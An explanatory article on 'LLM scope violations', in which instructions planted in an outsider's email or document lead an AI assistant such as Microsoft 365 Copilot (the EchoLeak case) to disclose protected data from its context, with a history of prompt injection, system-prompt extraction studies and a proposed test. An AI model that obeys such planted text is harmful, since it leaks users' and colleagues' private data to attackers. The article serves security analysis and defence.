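# LLM scope violation: how planted instructions make a language model disclose data from its context window

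## How an assistant fills its context window

An LLM scope violation is an attack in which instructions hidden in untrusted text, such as an email from a stranger, make an AI assistant's language model use private data alongside that text in its context window, without the user's consent. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, coined the term in June 2025 for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) described an attack that began with a single email and needed no mistake by the recipient. How such an attack could work depends on what the assistant puts in the context window before the model replies.

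### Tokens, the context window and the system prompt

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, each of which may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that an English token averages about four characters, so 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. The model takes a sequence of tokens, computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the sequence, and repeats until the reply is complete.

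The context window is all the text a model reads before it writes its next word, including instructions, conversation and retrieved documents. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used to train the model. In a scope violation, the attacker is after text in the context window, not training data.

Context windows have become very large. Every current Claude model in Anthropic's *Models overview* accepts a million tokens, whereas Claude Opus 4 accepted 200,000. Anthropic equates a million tokens with about 555,000 words on its current tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. That is enough for a good part of one person's mailbox. The window also fills up as a conversation goes on, because the assistant's code sends the earlier turns again with each new question. A document fetched for the first question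 may still be in the context at the fifth, unless the product trims old material to save room.

The first text in the window is usually the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on what the assistant is for and how it should behave. Chat systems label each message with a role. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the usual labels: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for what the person types and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies. Some providers add a "developer" role that ranks between system and user. Training teaches the model to favour the system prompt when a later message conflicts with it. Users do not normally see the system prompt, but the study's title suggests that it is not a safe place for secrets.

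### From question to answer

Suppose an employee in a firm's personnel office asks the firm's assistant how payroll works for staff on leave. The model's training did not include the firm's files, so it can answer only if the relevant pages are added to its context window.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the assistant automatically searches a document store for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Facebook's AI research group introduced the method in 2020 to address models' plausible but false answers about recent or specialised matters. RAG costs less than retraining a model, and the answers can change as soon as the documents do.

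Mu and colleagues divide the work among a retriever, a reranker and a generator. The retriever's work begins before anyone asks a question, when software splits the firm's documents into passages, or chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the payroll question arrives, the retriever converts it into numbers in the same way and selects the closest chunks. The reranker, a second model, sorts these more carefully and keeps the best few. The generator then joins the question and the remaining chunks into one prompt and passes it to the language model, which writes the answer.

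Very large chunks bury the relevant point, as Mu and colleagues explain, and very small ones break up the meaning of the text. Any workable size will bring in sentences that the user didn't ask for. If the firm's memo on leave pay uses a named colleague as an example and gives that colleague's salary, the salary enters the context window along with the rule.

Commercial assistants work in much the same way. In Microsoft's description of Copilot's architecture, the user enters a request in an application such as Word. Copilot then looks for related content through Microsoft Graph, the interface to the organisation's data, and adds what it finds to the request, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It sends the enlarged prompt to the language model and returns the response to the application. According to Microsoft's support pages, Copilot can draw on emails, files, chats, meetings, projects, the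 public web and anything the user attaches. For people with the paid add-on licence, access to work data is on by default.

Copilot retrieves only what the signed-in user has permission to read, which stops a junior employee from using it to browse the directors' files. But the permission check ignores who wrote each item. If the user works in personnel, Copilot can retrieve a payroll memo and a stranger's email from the user's inbox, and place both in the same context window without violating any permissions.

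### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of, or in addition to, those of the developer or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it in content the model reads, such as an email or web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of the indirect form in which a recruiter's system asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the system except by submitting a CV.

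People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "jailbreaking" only for getting a model to break its safety policies, and "prompt injection" for getting a model or application to treat an attacker's content as instructions. The two can overlap, but they need not in the payroll case, because a colleague's salary is not dangerous content and the personnel employee could properly ask for it.

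In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate text that contained an instruction to do something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when his prompt warned that the text might contain a trick. A day later, the software developer Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He explained that the problem mattered because developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed and sending the result to the model as a single string.

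Willison was not the first to notice the flaw. Preamble had reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May (*Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, 2022). But Willison's name for it stuck, and with it a comparison to SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text that a visitor enters in a form becomes part of a command to the site's database. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but he soon added that one OpenAI model already accepted instruction and input as separate fields and was still vulnerable. By April 2023 he thought such a fix "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the existing architecture. David C now considers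 the comparison dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a fix that may never come.

On 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers were soon making it post absurd messages they had made up. Another attack that Willison collected got a remote-work bot to repeat its instructions.

Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) named these two outcomes in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. Goal hijacking makes the model print text the attacker chooses, and prompt leaking makes it print the developer's instructions. They tried simple handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's stated goal, reached 58.6% for goal hijacking with hostile target text and 70% with harmless text. For prompt leaking, it reached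 23.6%. Greater capability didn't protect models in this test. The 58.6% came from text-davinci-002, the most capable model tested, while attacks hijacked the much weaker text-ada-001 in 13.8% of attempts. These models are long obsolete, and the percentages are only of historical interest.

In 2022, these applications gave the model only a developer's prompt and a user's input, so the only secret an attacker could steal was the prompt, and the attacker was the user. With retrieval, the context window can also contain other secrets, and the attacker can be someone other than the user.

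Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), when search engines and office software were just beginning to add chatbots. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. They argued that once an application retrieves documents, anyone who can write a document it is likely to retrieve can address the model, which blurs the line between data and instructions. An attacker could leave text on a public web page for a search to fetch, put it in a code repository, send it by email, or trick a user into copying and pasting it. When Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, read the page open in a user's browser, it followed instructions on that page that the user could not see.

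Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own GPT-4 test applications. They also described an attack they considered possible, in which a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends it on with no human involved. This is close to a scope violation, though the term did not exist until more than two years later.

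Sources disagree about how real the threat was by the end of 2024. Ravia, who had good reason to stress the novelty of the Aim Labs finding, acknowledged that earlier attacks had already extracted data, although they either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or tightly limited what could be taken. Reddy and Gujral (2025) understate this earlier work in *EchoLeak* when they write that such attacks were largely considered theoretical before EchoLeak, with no confirmed real-world breaches. The EchoLeak attack was also a researchers' demonstration, and no customers are known to have been harmed. The advance in 2025 was an attack on a major product that didn't need the victim's help.

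### The payroll question, with a stranger's email

The same problem can arise with the firm's assistant. Some days before the employee asks about leave, someone outside the firm emails the personnel office. The email appears to be about pay during leave, so the search for relevant passages returns it along with the internal memo. It also contains planted text, meaning instructions that an attacker has put in an email, document or page. Here the attacker instructs the assistant to provide pay figures from the surrounding material. The attacker has never seen the memo and does not need to know it exists.

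When the assistant has finished its search, the context holds four things:

| Source | Who wrote it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's developer | The developer |
| Question about payroll for staff on leave | The employee | The employee and the firm |
| Internal payroll memo, including a colleague's salary of 61,400 | The firm's payroll office | Payroll and personnel staff, including the employee |
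| Outside email containing planted text | A sender outside the firm | The sender and the employee |

The salary is protected data, which is information in the context that the author of the planted text has no right to see. Nothing improper has happened yet, because the employee is allowed to read both the memo and the email. A person who opened both could easily tell a colleague's document from a stranger's message.

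The assistant's code could also tell the memo from the email, because it fetched each from a known place and can look up who sent the email and who may open the memo. Most of this information is lost when the code prepares the model's input. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that software converts the list of labelled messages into one sequence of tokens, often including special control tokens that mark the roles. These can separate the system prompt from the question but not the memo from the email, because a role label for retrieved material applies equally to both. The developer can write "from an external sender" above the email, but this only adds more tokens to the same sequence.

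An older guide, Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, states more directly that language models have no built-in special handling for roles, even after training for chat. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) likewise describes system instructions, user queries and retrieved content as a single continuous stream. The information in the last two columns of the table therefore exists in the assistant's code, where a program could check it, but the model receives one sequence of tokens containing both the salary and the stranger's instructions.

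## What counts as a scope violation, and how it differs from classic prompt injection

Ravia defines an LLM scope violation as a case where an attacker's specific instructions, arriving in untrusted input, make the model "attend to trusted data in the model's context without the user's explicit consent". The payroll example is a scope violation if the stranger's instructions make the model attend to the salary without that consent.

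Together with Ravia's commentary, that gives four conditions for a scope violation: the instructions come from an untrusted source, they extend beyond the document that contains them, they involve trusted data, and the user has not explicitly agreed.

### The four conditions

Ravia's example draws the line of trust around the organisation, so an email from outside is "underprivileged" and data from inside is privileged. This works for a stranger's email but less well for a colleague's message. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* lists a 2024 incident in Slack, the workplace chat service, where a message planted in a public channel made Slack's AI assistant leak data from the victim's private channels. Any ordinary member of a Slack workspace can post in its public channels, so whoever planted such a message could be a coworker. It is safer to ask whether the person who wrote a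 particular text has the right to read a particular item, such as a memo.

The word "trusted" needs similar care because it describes where data came from, while the harm depends on who is allowed to read it. A firm's holiday calendar, for example, is internal but isn't secret. The firm would be in serious trouble, however, if its assistant gave a rival the confidential contract terms that a client had emailed. Ravia's reading treats data from outside the firm as untrusted, so the definition excludes the client's email. The term "protected data" covers the email because the rival has no right to see it.

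An email that refers to information outside its own scope is suspicious, but that alone doesn't show it is an attack. Ravia calls such a reference the core red flag of the attack. Most instructions in an ordinary email concern the email itself, such as a request to note a new address given below, whereas the planted text in the payroll example concerns pay figures that its author has never seen. But innocent emails also ask for outside information. A supplier may ask for an order number, or a job applicant may ask when the interviews will be, and the recipient decides whether to answer. Ravia concedes that a reader could easily take the instructions in the EchoLeak email as meant for the recipient, which makes such an email hard to detect.

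Ravia does not define the remaining condition, consent. It makes sense only if consent covers a purpose and a recipient, because nearly every answer from a retrieval system would lack consent if each document needed approval. The employee never explicitly approved the use of the payroll memo, which the assistant found and added to the context. The employee wants the assistant to use the memo to answer a question about leave, and has not asked it to give a colleague's salary to a stranger.

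None of the four conditions requires the data to leave the assistant. If the planted text makes the model include the salary in a reply that only the employee sees, that is already a scope violation. Exfiltration, the transfer of protected data to a place the attacker can read, is a further step. In EchoLeak, according to Ravia, everything in the context was at risk: the whole chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the organisation's files and messages, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation.

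### A deputy with two masters

Ravia argues that a scope violation breaks the principle of least privilege, the computer security rule that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. Ravia compares it to a "suid binary" on a Unix computer, a program that runs with the rights of the account that owns it instead of the rights of the user who starts it. This lets ordinary users change their own passwords even though only the administrator may write to the password file. The arrangement is safe as long as the program restricts what users can do with it. If it has a flaw, a user can use the program's rights to reach files they could not open directly.

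In this analogy, the email is a program with few rights, the language model is the suid program, and the salary is the file. The analogy is imperfect because the employee, rather than the email, starts the assistant, and the email comes in with the search results.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an older and closer parallel at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns code into a form the machine can run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics on its own use, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in its home directory, where the company kept its billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the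 debugging output replaced the billing records.

No single line of the compiler's code was wrong. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It "serves two masters", the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which authority to use for which file. The assistant in the payroll example is in a similar position. It can open the memo because it acts for the employee, but it also takes in text from a stranger who could never open it. Hardy's user ran the compiler personally and destroyed a file, whereas the author of planted text never uses the assistant directly and wants to read data.

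A larger difference is in the remedy. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't direct output to it just by knowing its name, so the compiler doesn't have to judge whether a name looks suspicious. This works because the compiler writes statistics in one part of its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer can attach the right authority to each.

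A language model has no such places to attach anything. David C accepts the confused deputy as a better comparison than SQL injection but calls language models "inherently confusable". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that with a model they can only make the confusion rarer and its consequences smaller. The same article cites a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. David C applies this rule to tools. If it also applied to documents, the assistant would lose access to the payroll memo once the stranger's email entered the context, and could not use the memo to answer the employee. A scope violation breaks exactly this rule, but products that search mail and files together don't simply adopt it because they would lose such answers.

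### A test: swap the planted text

The definition requires that the attacker's instructions *make* the model use the data, but Ravia gives no way to check whether they do. One can build a test from noninterference, a property that the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, though neither they nor Aim Labs proposed the test in this form.

In Goguen and Meseguer's definition, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. A tester can check whether a system keeps a secret by changing the secret and watching what an outsider sees. If changing the salary in a memo from 61,400 to 58,900 changes anything the outsider sees, information has leaked. This check doesn't show who caused the leak, so to test for a scope violation, the tester must also change the outsider's text.

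The procedure holds the employee's request and the retrieved documents fixed. In one set of runs the email contains the planted text. In the other, the tester replaces the planted text with inert text, such as a few dull remarks about leave pay, keeping the sender, the length and the position in the context the same. (Deleting the email would be a poor control, because the retriever might fill the gap with a different document, and then two things would have changed.) Write *r* for the request, *d* for everything else in the context, *a* for the planted text and *b* for the inert text. Let *L* be the event that protected data reaches a reader with no right to it. The effect of the planted text is then

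P(*L* | *r*, *d*, *a*) − P(*L* | *r*, *d*, *b*)

A positive difference means the planted text makes disclosure more likely. The difference is between probabilities because a model usually picks each token partly at random from the likely ones, so the same context can produce a leak on one run and a harmless answer on another.

Suppose a tester makes 20 runs with the planted text and 20 with the inert text, and the salary reaches the stranger in 18 of the first group and none of the second. The estimated effect is 18/20 − 0/20, or 90 percentage points. If the planted text made no difference, the chance that all 18 disclosures would fall in the runs with that text is about one in 600 million. The zero is less certain, because a product that leaked on 14% of runs without any attack would still produce 20 clean runs about one time in twenty.

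Two disclosures with the stranger's instructions and none without them would prove little, since that split would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, and the tester should do more runs. Six disclosures in each case would show that the product leaks salaries, but not that the stranger's instructions contribute. The assistant might, for example, be copying its replies to the wrong people.

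Changing the salary as well guards against mistaking an invented figure for a leaked one, since a model might make up a plausible salary to satisfy the planted text. If the salary in the memo is changed from 61,400 to 58,900 and the figure that reaches the stranger changes to match, that figure came from the memo.

This test is stricter than Aim Labs' definition because *L* counts only data that arrives. To match the definition, a tester can look for the salary in the model's raw output, before any filter acts on it. The two measurements can differ widely for one product, for example if the model follows planted text on most runs but the assistant lets almost no data out.

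Neither measurement shows whether a disclosure was made with consent. For example, the firm's outside accountant might email to ask for the pay figures, and the employee might tell the assistant to reply with whatever the accountant needs. Replacing the accountant's request with inert text would stop the assistant from sending the figures, and the counts might again be 18 and 0. But the disclosure is proper if the accountant is entitled to the figures. The tester therefore has to establish who may read what, and what the user asked for, before counting anything.

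### Neighbouring failures

Several other language model failures look like scope violations, and news reports tend to call them all prompt injection or data leaks. They differ in who supplies the instructions, what is taken and who receives it.

| Failure | Who instructs the model | What is taken | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | The user, or an outsider through planted text | Nothing; the attacker chooses what the model writes | Whoever reads the output |
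| System-prompt extraction by a user | The user | The developer's instructions and any secrets in them | The same user |
| Poisoned answer | Nobody need do so; an outsider's document states something false | Nothing | The user, who gets a wrong answer |
| Accidental disclosure | No attacker | Private data | Someone with no right to it, by chance |
| Scope violation | An outsider, through planted text | Protected data from elsewhere in the context | The attacker, if the data gets out |

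Goal hijacking can happen through direct or indirect prompt injection. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* describes a direct case from 2023, in which a customer told a car dealership's chatbot to agree with anything customers said and then got it to accept one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. It also cites an indirect case from 2025, when researchers at 14 universities were found to have hidden text in their own papers telling any AI reviewer to be positive. This was indirect prompt injection because the text was planted and the user was unsuspecting, but it was not a scope violation because the researchers wanted a good review and took no data.

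System-prompt extraction does take data, but the attacker is the user. The same study put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of each of 363 models and told the model to protect it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to talk each model into revealing the code, and succeeded with 296 of them. This shows that models are bad at keeping secrets from their users. In the payroll case, the user is entitled to the secret, and the attacker, who is not, never speaks to the model directly.

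Accidental disclosure does not require an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes the typical case, in which users enter personal data, financial data or passwords by mistake and the system later exposes them to other users. The swap test separates this from a scope violation because the leak happens whether or not a stranger has written anything.

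A scope violation need not involve any disobedience, although people often imagine prompt injection as making a model abandon its training or disobey its instructions. The title of Perez and Ribeiro's 2022 paper, *Ignore Previous Prompt*, fits that picture, as does the experiment with the 16-character code, where the model could reveal the code only by disobeying the system prompt. The payroll assistant's standing instructions, by contrast, are to answer employees' questions from the firm's documents, and the planted text adds a second task, to include pay figures from the surrounding material. A model can explain leave pay correctly, as instructed, and include the figures as well. In Reddy and Gujral's account of EchoLeak, Copilot's reply likewise answers the user's question, with the stolen data in an extra element that would look to the victim like a broken image or link.

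*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* counts an injection as successful when the model completes the attacker's task *instead of* its original one, which would exclude the payroll case. The paper also describes how developers try to teach models to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above retrieved text. It describes this ranking as deciding which instruction the model should follow when it cannot follow both. In the payroll case the model can follow both, so there may be no conflict for the ranking to resolve unless the developer has expressly forbidden the model to take instructions from retrieved text.

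### Does it need its own name?

Aim Labs does not present the scope violation as separate from prompt injection. Ravia places the EchoLeak chain under LLM01, LLM02 and LLM04, three categories in a list kept by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP is a non-profit foundation whose rankings of software risks many companies use as a checklist. In its *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps*, LLM02 is sensitive information disclosure and LLM04 is data and model poisoning. Ravia considers indirect prompt injection, under LLM01, the "best classification".

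Reddy and Gujral use OWASP's 2023 edition and reach a different result. They classify the attack step by step, spreading it over five categories: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and overreliance. The categories name weaknesses, and one attack can exploit several, so the disagreement is less serious than it looks. Still, the disagreement lends some support to Ravia's complaint that existing frameworks are too coarse, since no category on the list describes text from one source drawing on data from another.

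OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August, and none of its ten categories is called scope violation. The nearest new one is Hidden Context Exposure. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security company, it widens the old entry on system-prompt leakage to cover tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the context that the user cannot see. The category still mainly concerns material hidden from the user, whereas the user is allowed to see the payroll memo and the stranger is not. One of the exits EchoLeak used, software that automatically fetches outside resources mentioned in a model's output, falls under Improper Output Handling. A scope violation in 2026 is therefore still spread over several entries.

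The way people classify incidents may also affect the statistics. For the 2026 edition of its ranking, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote of practitioners counted for the rest. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone. OWASP attributes this to companies' efforts at defence, which keep clean exploits out of the databases. Some thefts that began with planted text may also appear in the record as disclosures, because the victims noticed the loss of data rather than the text.

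Ravia argues for a more specific name by pointing to the history of the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory (the buffer) than fits, overwriting whatever comes next. In a stack overflow, the overwritten memory is on the stack, which also holds the address the program should return to after finishing its current task. An attacker who changes that address controls what the program does next. Once engineers had singled out this kind of overflow, they could design a defence for it called the stack canary. The program places a known value between the buffer and the return address, checks it before returning, and stops if it has changed. Canaries don't protect against overflows elsewhere in memory, and Ravia argues that nobody would have thought of them while working only with the general term.

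The comparison with buffer overflows is useful for naming the problem, but it makes a defence look easier than it is. A canary works because the buffer and the return address have known positions, and anything that runs from one to the other must cross the gap between them. There is no known gap inside a language model between the stranger's email and the memo. The assistant's code can track where each document came from and where each reply is going, so engineers would have to build any equivalent of a canary there, outside the model.

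Willison (2025) objected to the new name on the day Aim Labs published. His post, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, which shares its title with Ravia's article, called the attack an extended variant of thefts that researchers had already found in a dozen products. He did not think the pattern was new or particularly needed a term, since the underlying fault was still that models cannot take account of where their tokens came from.

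Five days later, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) listed 14 earlier cases from April 2023 to February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack and an earlier Microsoft Copilot. Vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. The post described the danger differently. A system is open to this kind of theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, which Willison called the lethal trifecta.

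The trifecta describes a system, and a developer can check for it on a diagram before any attack, whereas a scope violation is an event. The payroll assistant has access to the memo and reads outside email, so it has the trifecta if its replies can also carry data to the outside. A scope violation can occur even in a system that cannot send data out, where the planted text only affects what the employee reads. The trifecta is more useful for deciding what to build or which tools to connect, because it identifies something that can be removed. For someone working out afterwards why a salary turned up in a reply, "scope violation" is more exact than "prompt injection", which would also cover the rigged paper reviews. Willison is right about whether the mechanism is new, and Ravia comes close to admitting it through the choice of category.

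The verb "attend" is also a problem in the definition, because attention is the name of the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens in its context when it computes the next one. In that technical sense, a model attends to the salary whenever the memo is in its context, even if it completely ignores the planted text, so the attacker's instructions can't be the cause. The definition works only if "attend to" means "use", so that the planted text must cause the salary to affect what the model writes or does. The swap test can measure that effect without looking inside the model.

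Consent remains vague even when it is tied to a purpose and a recipient. Suppose the assistant asks whether it may load an image, and the employee clicks yes without knowing that the image request will contain a colleague's salary. The employee has explicitly agreed to load the image. By any sensible standard this isn't consent to disclose the salary, but Aim Labs' definition includes no standard for consent, and a vendor could argue that it is.

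The meaning of "scope violation" has already begun to drift. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (*Fortune*), describes it as tricking a model into accessing or exposing data beyond what it is "authorized or intended to handle". Copilot was authorised to handle the data in EchoLeak, so an investigator who took "authorized" literally would look for a broken permission check and not find one. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (Narayan, Singh and Baskar, 2026) lists scope violation as a class of vulnerability and pairs it with stricter rules on where a browser may load content from. Such rules can block a route for data to leave, but they don't affect whether the model uses the data. Willison has complained that people guess what a new term means from its words and never look up the definition, as happened with "prompt injection". People may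 likewise guess from "scope" that the model went beyond its permissions.

Aim Labs also had a commercial interest in the name. Ravia's article states that existing public guardrails do not stop scope violations and that Aim Labs has developed one that does, suitable for all AI agents and retrieval systems. It gives no test results. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that the basic flaw was that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that the long-term fix would be to fundamentally redesign how agents work. Goldman reported that the company was offering its clients interim mitigations. Willison is deeply suspicious of guardrail products in general because their makers tend to advertise that they catch about 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying.

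## Why retrieval puts planted text beside protected data

A stranger's email becomes dangerous when an assistant copies it into the context window along with data worth stealing. Most office assistants use a search to choose what goes into the context. The search covers everything the user may open, including protected data such as a payroll memo. It ranks text by how well it matches the user's question, so it can also select the stranger's email.

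### How outside text reaches the search results

Email is the simplest way to plant text, because anyone who knows an address can write to it. Greshake and colleagues had already identified web pages as a route. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) also describes customer reviews and support tickets that feed the document store. The operator opened these channels on purpose. A single planted document in a shared store can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

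Software then indexes the new text so that the assistant can find it. A November 2024 version of Microsoft's *Semantic index for Copilot* describes two indexes. One covers the whole organisation and draws on files that at least two people can open in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The other belongs to a single user and covers that person's mailbox, so a stranger's email would go there.

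The lists of numbers that represent the user's question and each chunk are called vectors, and the retriever needs a measure of how close two of them are. Mu and colleagues list several in common use, among them cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the vectors. For a question *q* and a passage *p*,

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The top line multiplies each number in *q* by the number in the same position in *p* and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing the top by the bottom gives 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

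Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the ranking. Let the employee's question about leave pay be the vector (0.80, 0.60), which has length 1.

| Passage | Vector | *q* · *p* | Length of *p* | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted email | (0.70, 0.71) | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| Payroll memo | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.96 |
| Canteen menu | (0, 1) | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.60 |

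For the email, the numerator is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.71 = 0.986, and dividing by 0.997 gives about 0.99. An assistant that keeps the two highest-scoring passages therefore retrieves the email and the memo but not the menu. The formula doesn't account for who wrote a passage or who may read it.

The email scored well above what it needed. Before it arrived, the top two passages were the memo and the menu, so it had to beat the menu's score of 0.60. Planted text only has to outscore the weakest genuine passage that would otherwise be retrieved, which is easier in a firm with one good document on the subject than in a firm with twenty.

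If the assistant kept only one passage, it would keep the stranger's email and leave out the memo, so the model would have no salary to disclose. The employee would also get a useless answer. Keeping more passages makes it more likely that the right document is among them, but it also makes it more likely that planted text and protected data appear together.

The email and the memo are also close to each other, with a similarity of 0.99. Both are close to the question, so they must be fairly close to each other. The angle between the question and the email is about 8.5 degrees, and the angle between the question and the memo is about 16.3 degrees, so the angle between the email and the memo can't exceed the sum of the two, about 24.8 degrees, however many dimensions the vectors have. An attacker who writes about leave pay to match questions about leave pay will therefore produce text whose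 vector is close to those of the firm's own documents on the subject.

Commercial search is more complicated than this. According to Mu and colleagues, the usual design is now hybrid search, which combines vectors with keyword matching. Microsoft also ranks results using information about the user's close colleagues. This might well lower a stranger's email in the results, although Microsoft presents it as a way to find relevant material, not as a defence.

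### The search runs with all the user's permissions

Copilot searches the user's mail, files and chats, but Microsoft filters out anything the user doesn't have permission to open. Microsoft also sells this kind of filter to developers who build their own assistants. The developer's code passes the user's sign-in token to Microsoft's search service, which returns only results that the user is allowed to see.

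Filters like these are good at enforcing permissions. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect RAG systems, cites a test in which the database itself enforced the permissions. Leaks between customers sharing the system fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. A drop from two leaks to none is weak evidence by itself, but there is good reason to expect zero because the database never returns the forbidden rows. According to the survey, leaks return when the permission labels contain errors or when software has to infer permissions from ordinary language.

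A scope violation gets past even a perfect permission filter because the filter checks the user's permissions, not those of the attacker who planted the instructions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines *R* as the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource. The paper calls an agent a confused deputy when (agent, resource) is in *R* but (user, resource) is not. In its example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and an agent with administrator rights supplies the list. Developers can prevent the confused deputy problem by making the agent act with the user's permissions, as Copilot does.

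The payroll case has a different pattern:

(employee, memo) ∈ *R*, but (stranger, memo) ∉ *R*

The filter checks the first pair, finds it in *R* and lets the memo through. It never checks the second pair because the stranger has not signed in or asked for anything. Hardy's broader idea of a deputy with two masters fits this case, but the narrower definition does not, because the assistant has no rights that the employee lacks. An administrator who audited the memo and the email separately would find both sets of permissions correct, because those permissions control who can open a document, not whose text may influence what the assistant does with it.

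In the payroll case, the search is over before the model reads the email, so the attacker can reach only what the employee's question retrieved and anything else already in the context. Other designs let the outsider's text steer the search itself. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an email assistant whose user, Alice, asks it to draft a reply to Bob. The assistant searches Alice's mailbox using both her request and Bob's email, because a good reply needs the background to what Bob wrote about. But Bob's email contains planted text about a project's revenue, so the search fetches the revenue figure, and the draft passes it to Bob in a form that Alice is unlikely to notice.

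Bob can't read any of Alice's data and can only send her email. Bhatt and colleagues point out that Alice's manager might send her exactly the same request for good reasons, so whether to answer it depends on who is asking, not on the wording. They use the attack to illustrate a design flaw and give no success rate for it. The researchers, who all work at Microsoft, conclude that a system must check the permissions of everyone involved in an exchange, but Microsoft's product pages describe a check on the current user alone.

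An agent that can run its own searches puts even more data at risk. After reading the planted text, it can search again, which exposes anything the user could find as well as the passages retrieved with the email.

### Over-shared files

How much an attacker can take therefore depends on how much the user has permission to open, which is often more than anyone intended. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and only six, all in the personnel office, can open the payroll memo. An attacker's planted email can expose the memo only through the assistants of those six. If somebody saves the memo in a folder that the whole firm can open, any of the 1,000 assistants can retrieve it. Most employees would not know the file was there, but an assistant that searches by meaning will still find it.

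This can cause trouble even without an attacker. Bhatt and colleagues cite a news report from November 2024 in which Microsoft's customers discovered that Copilot could let staff read personnel documents and the chief executive's emails. Microsoft recommends "just enough access", where each person can open only what their job requires. For especially sensitive sites, such as those with payroll or financial records, Microsoft tells administrators how to keep the content out of the index, which also removes it from ordinary search. Microsoft also limits one common form of over-sharing. If an employee creates a link that works for everyone in the organisation, the file stays out of the organisation-wide index and is added only to the personal indexes of people who open the link.

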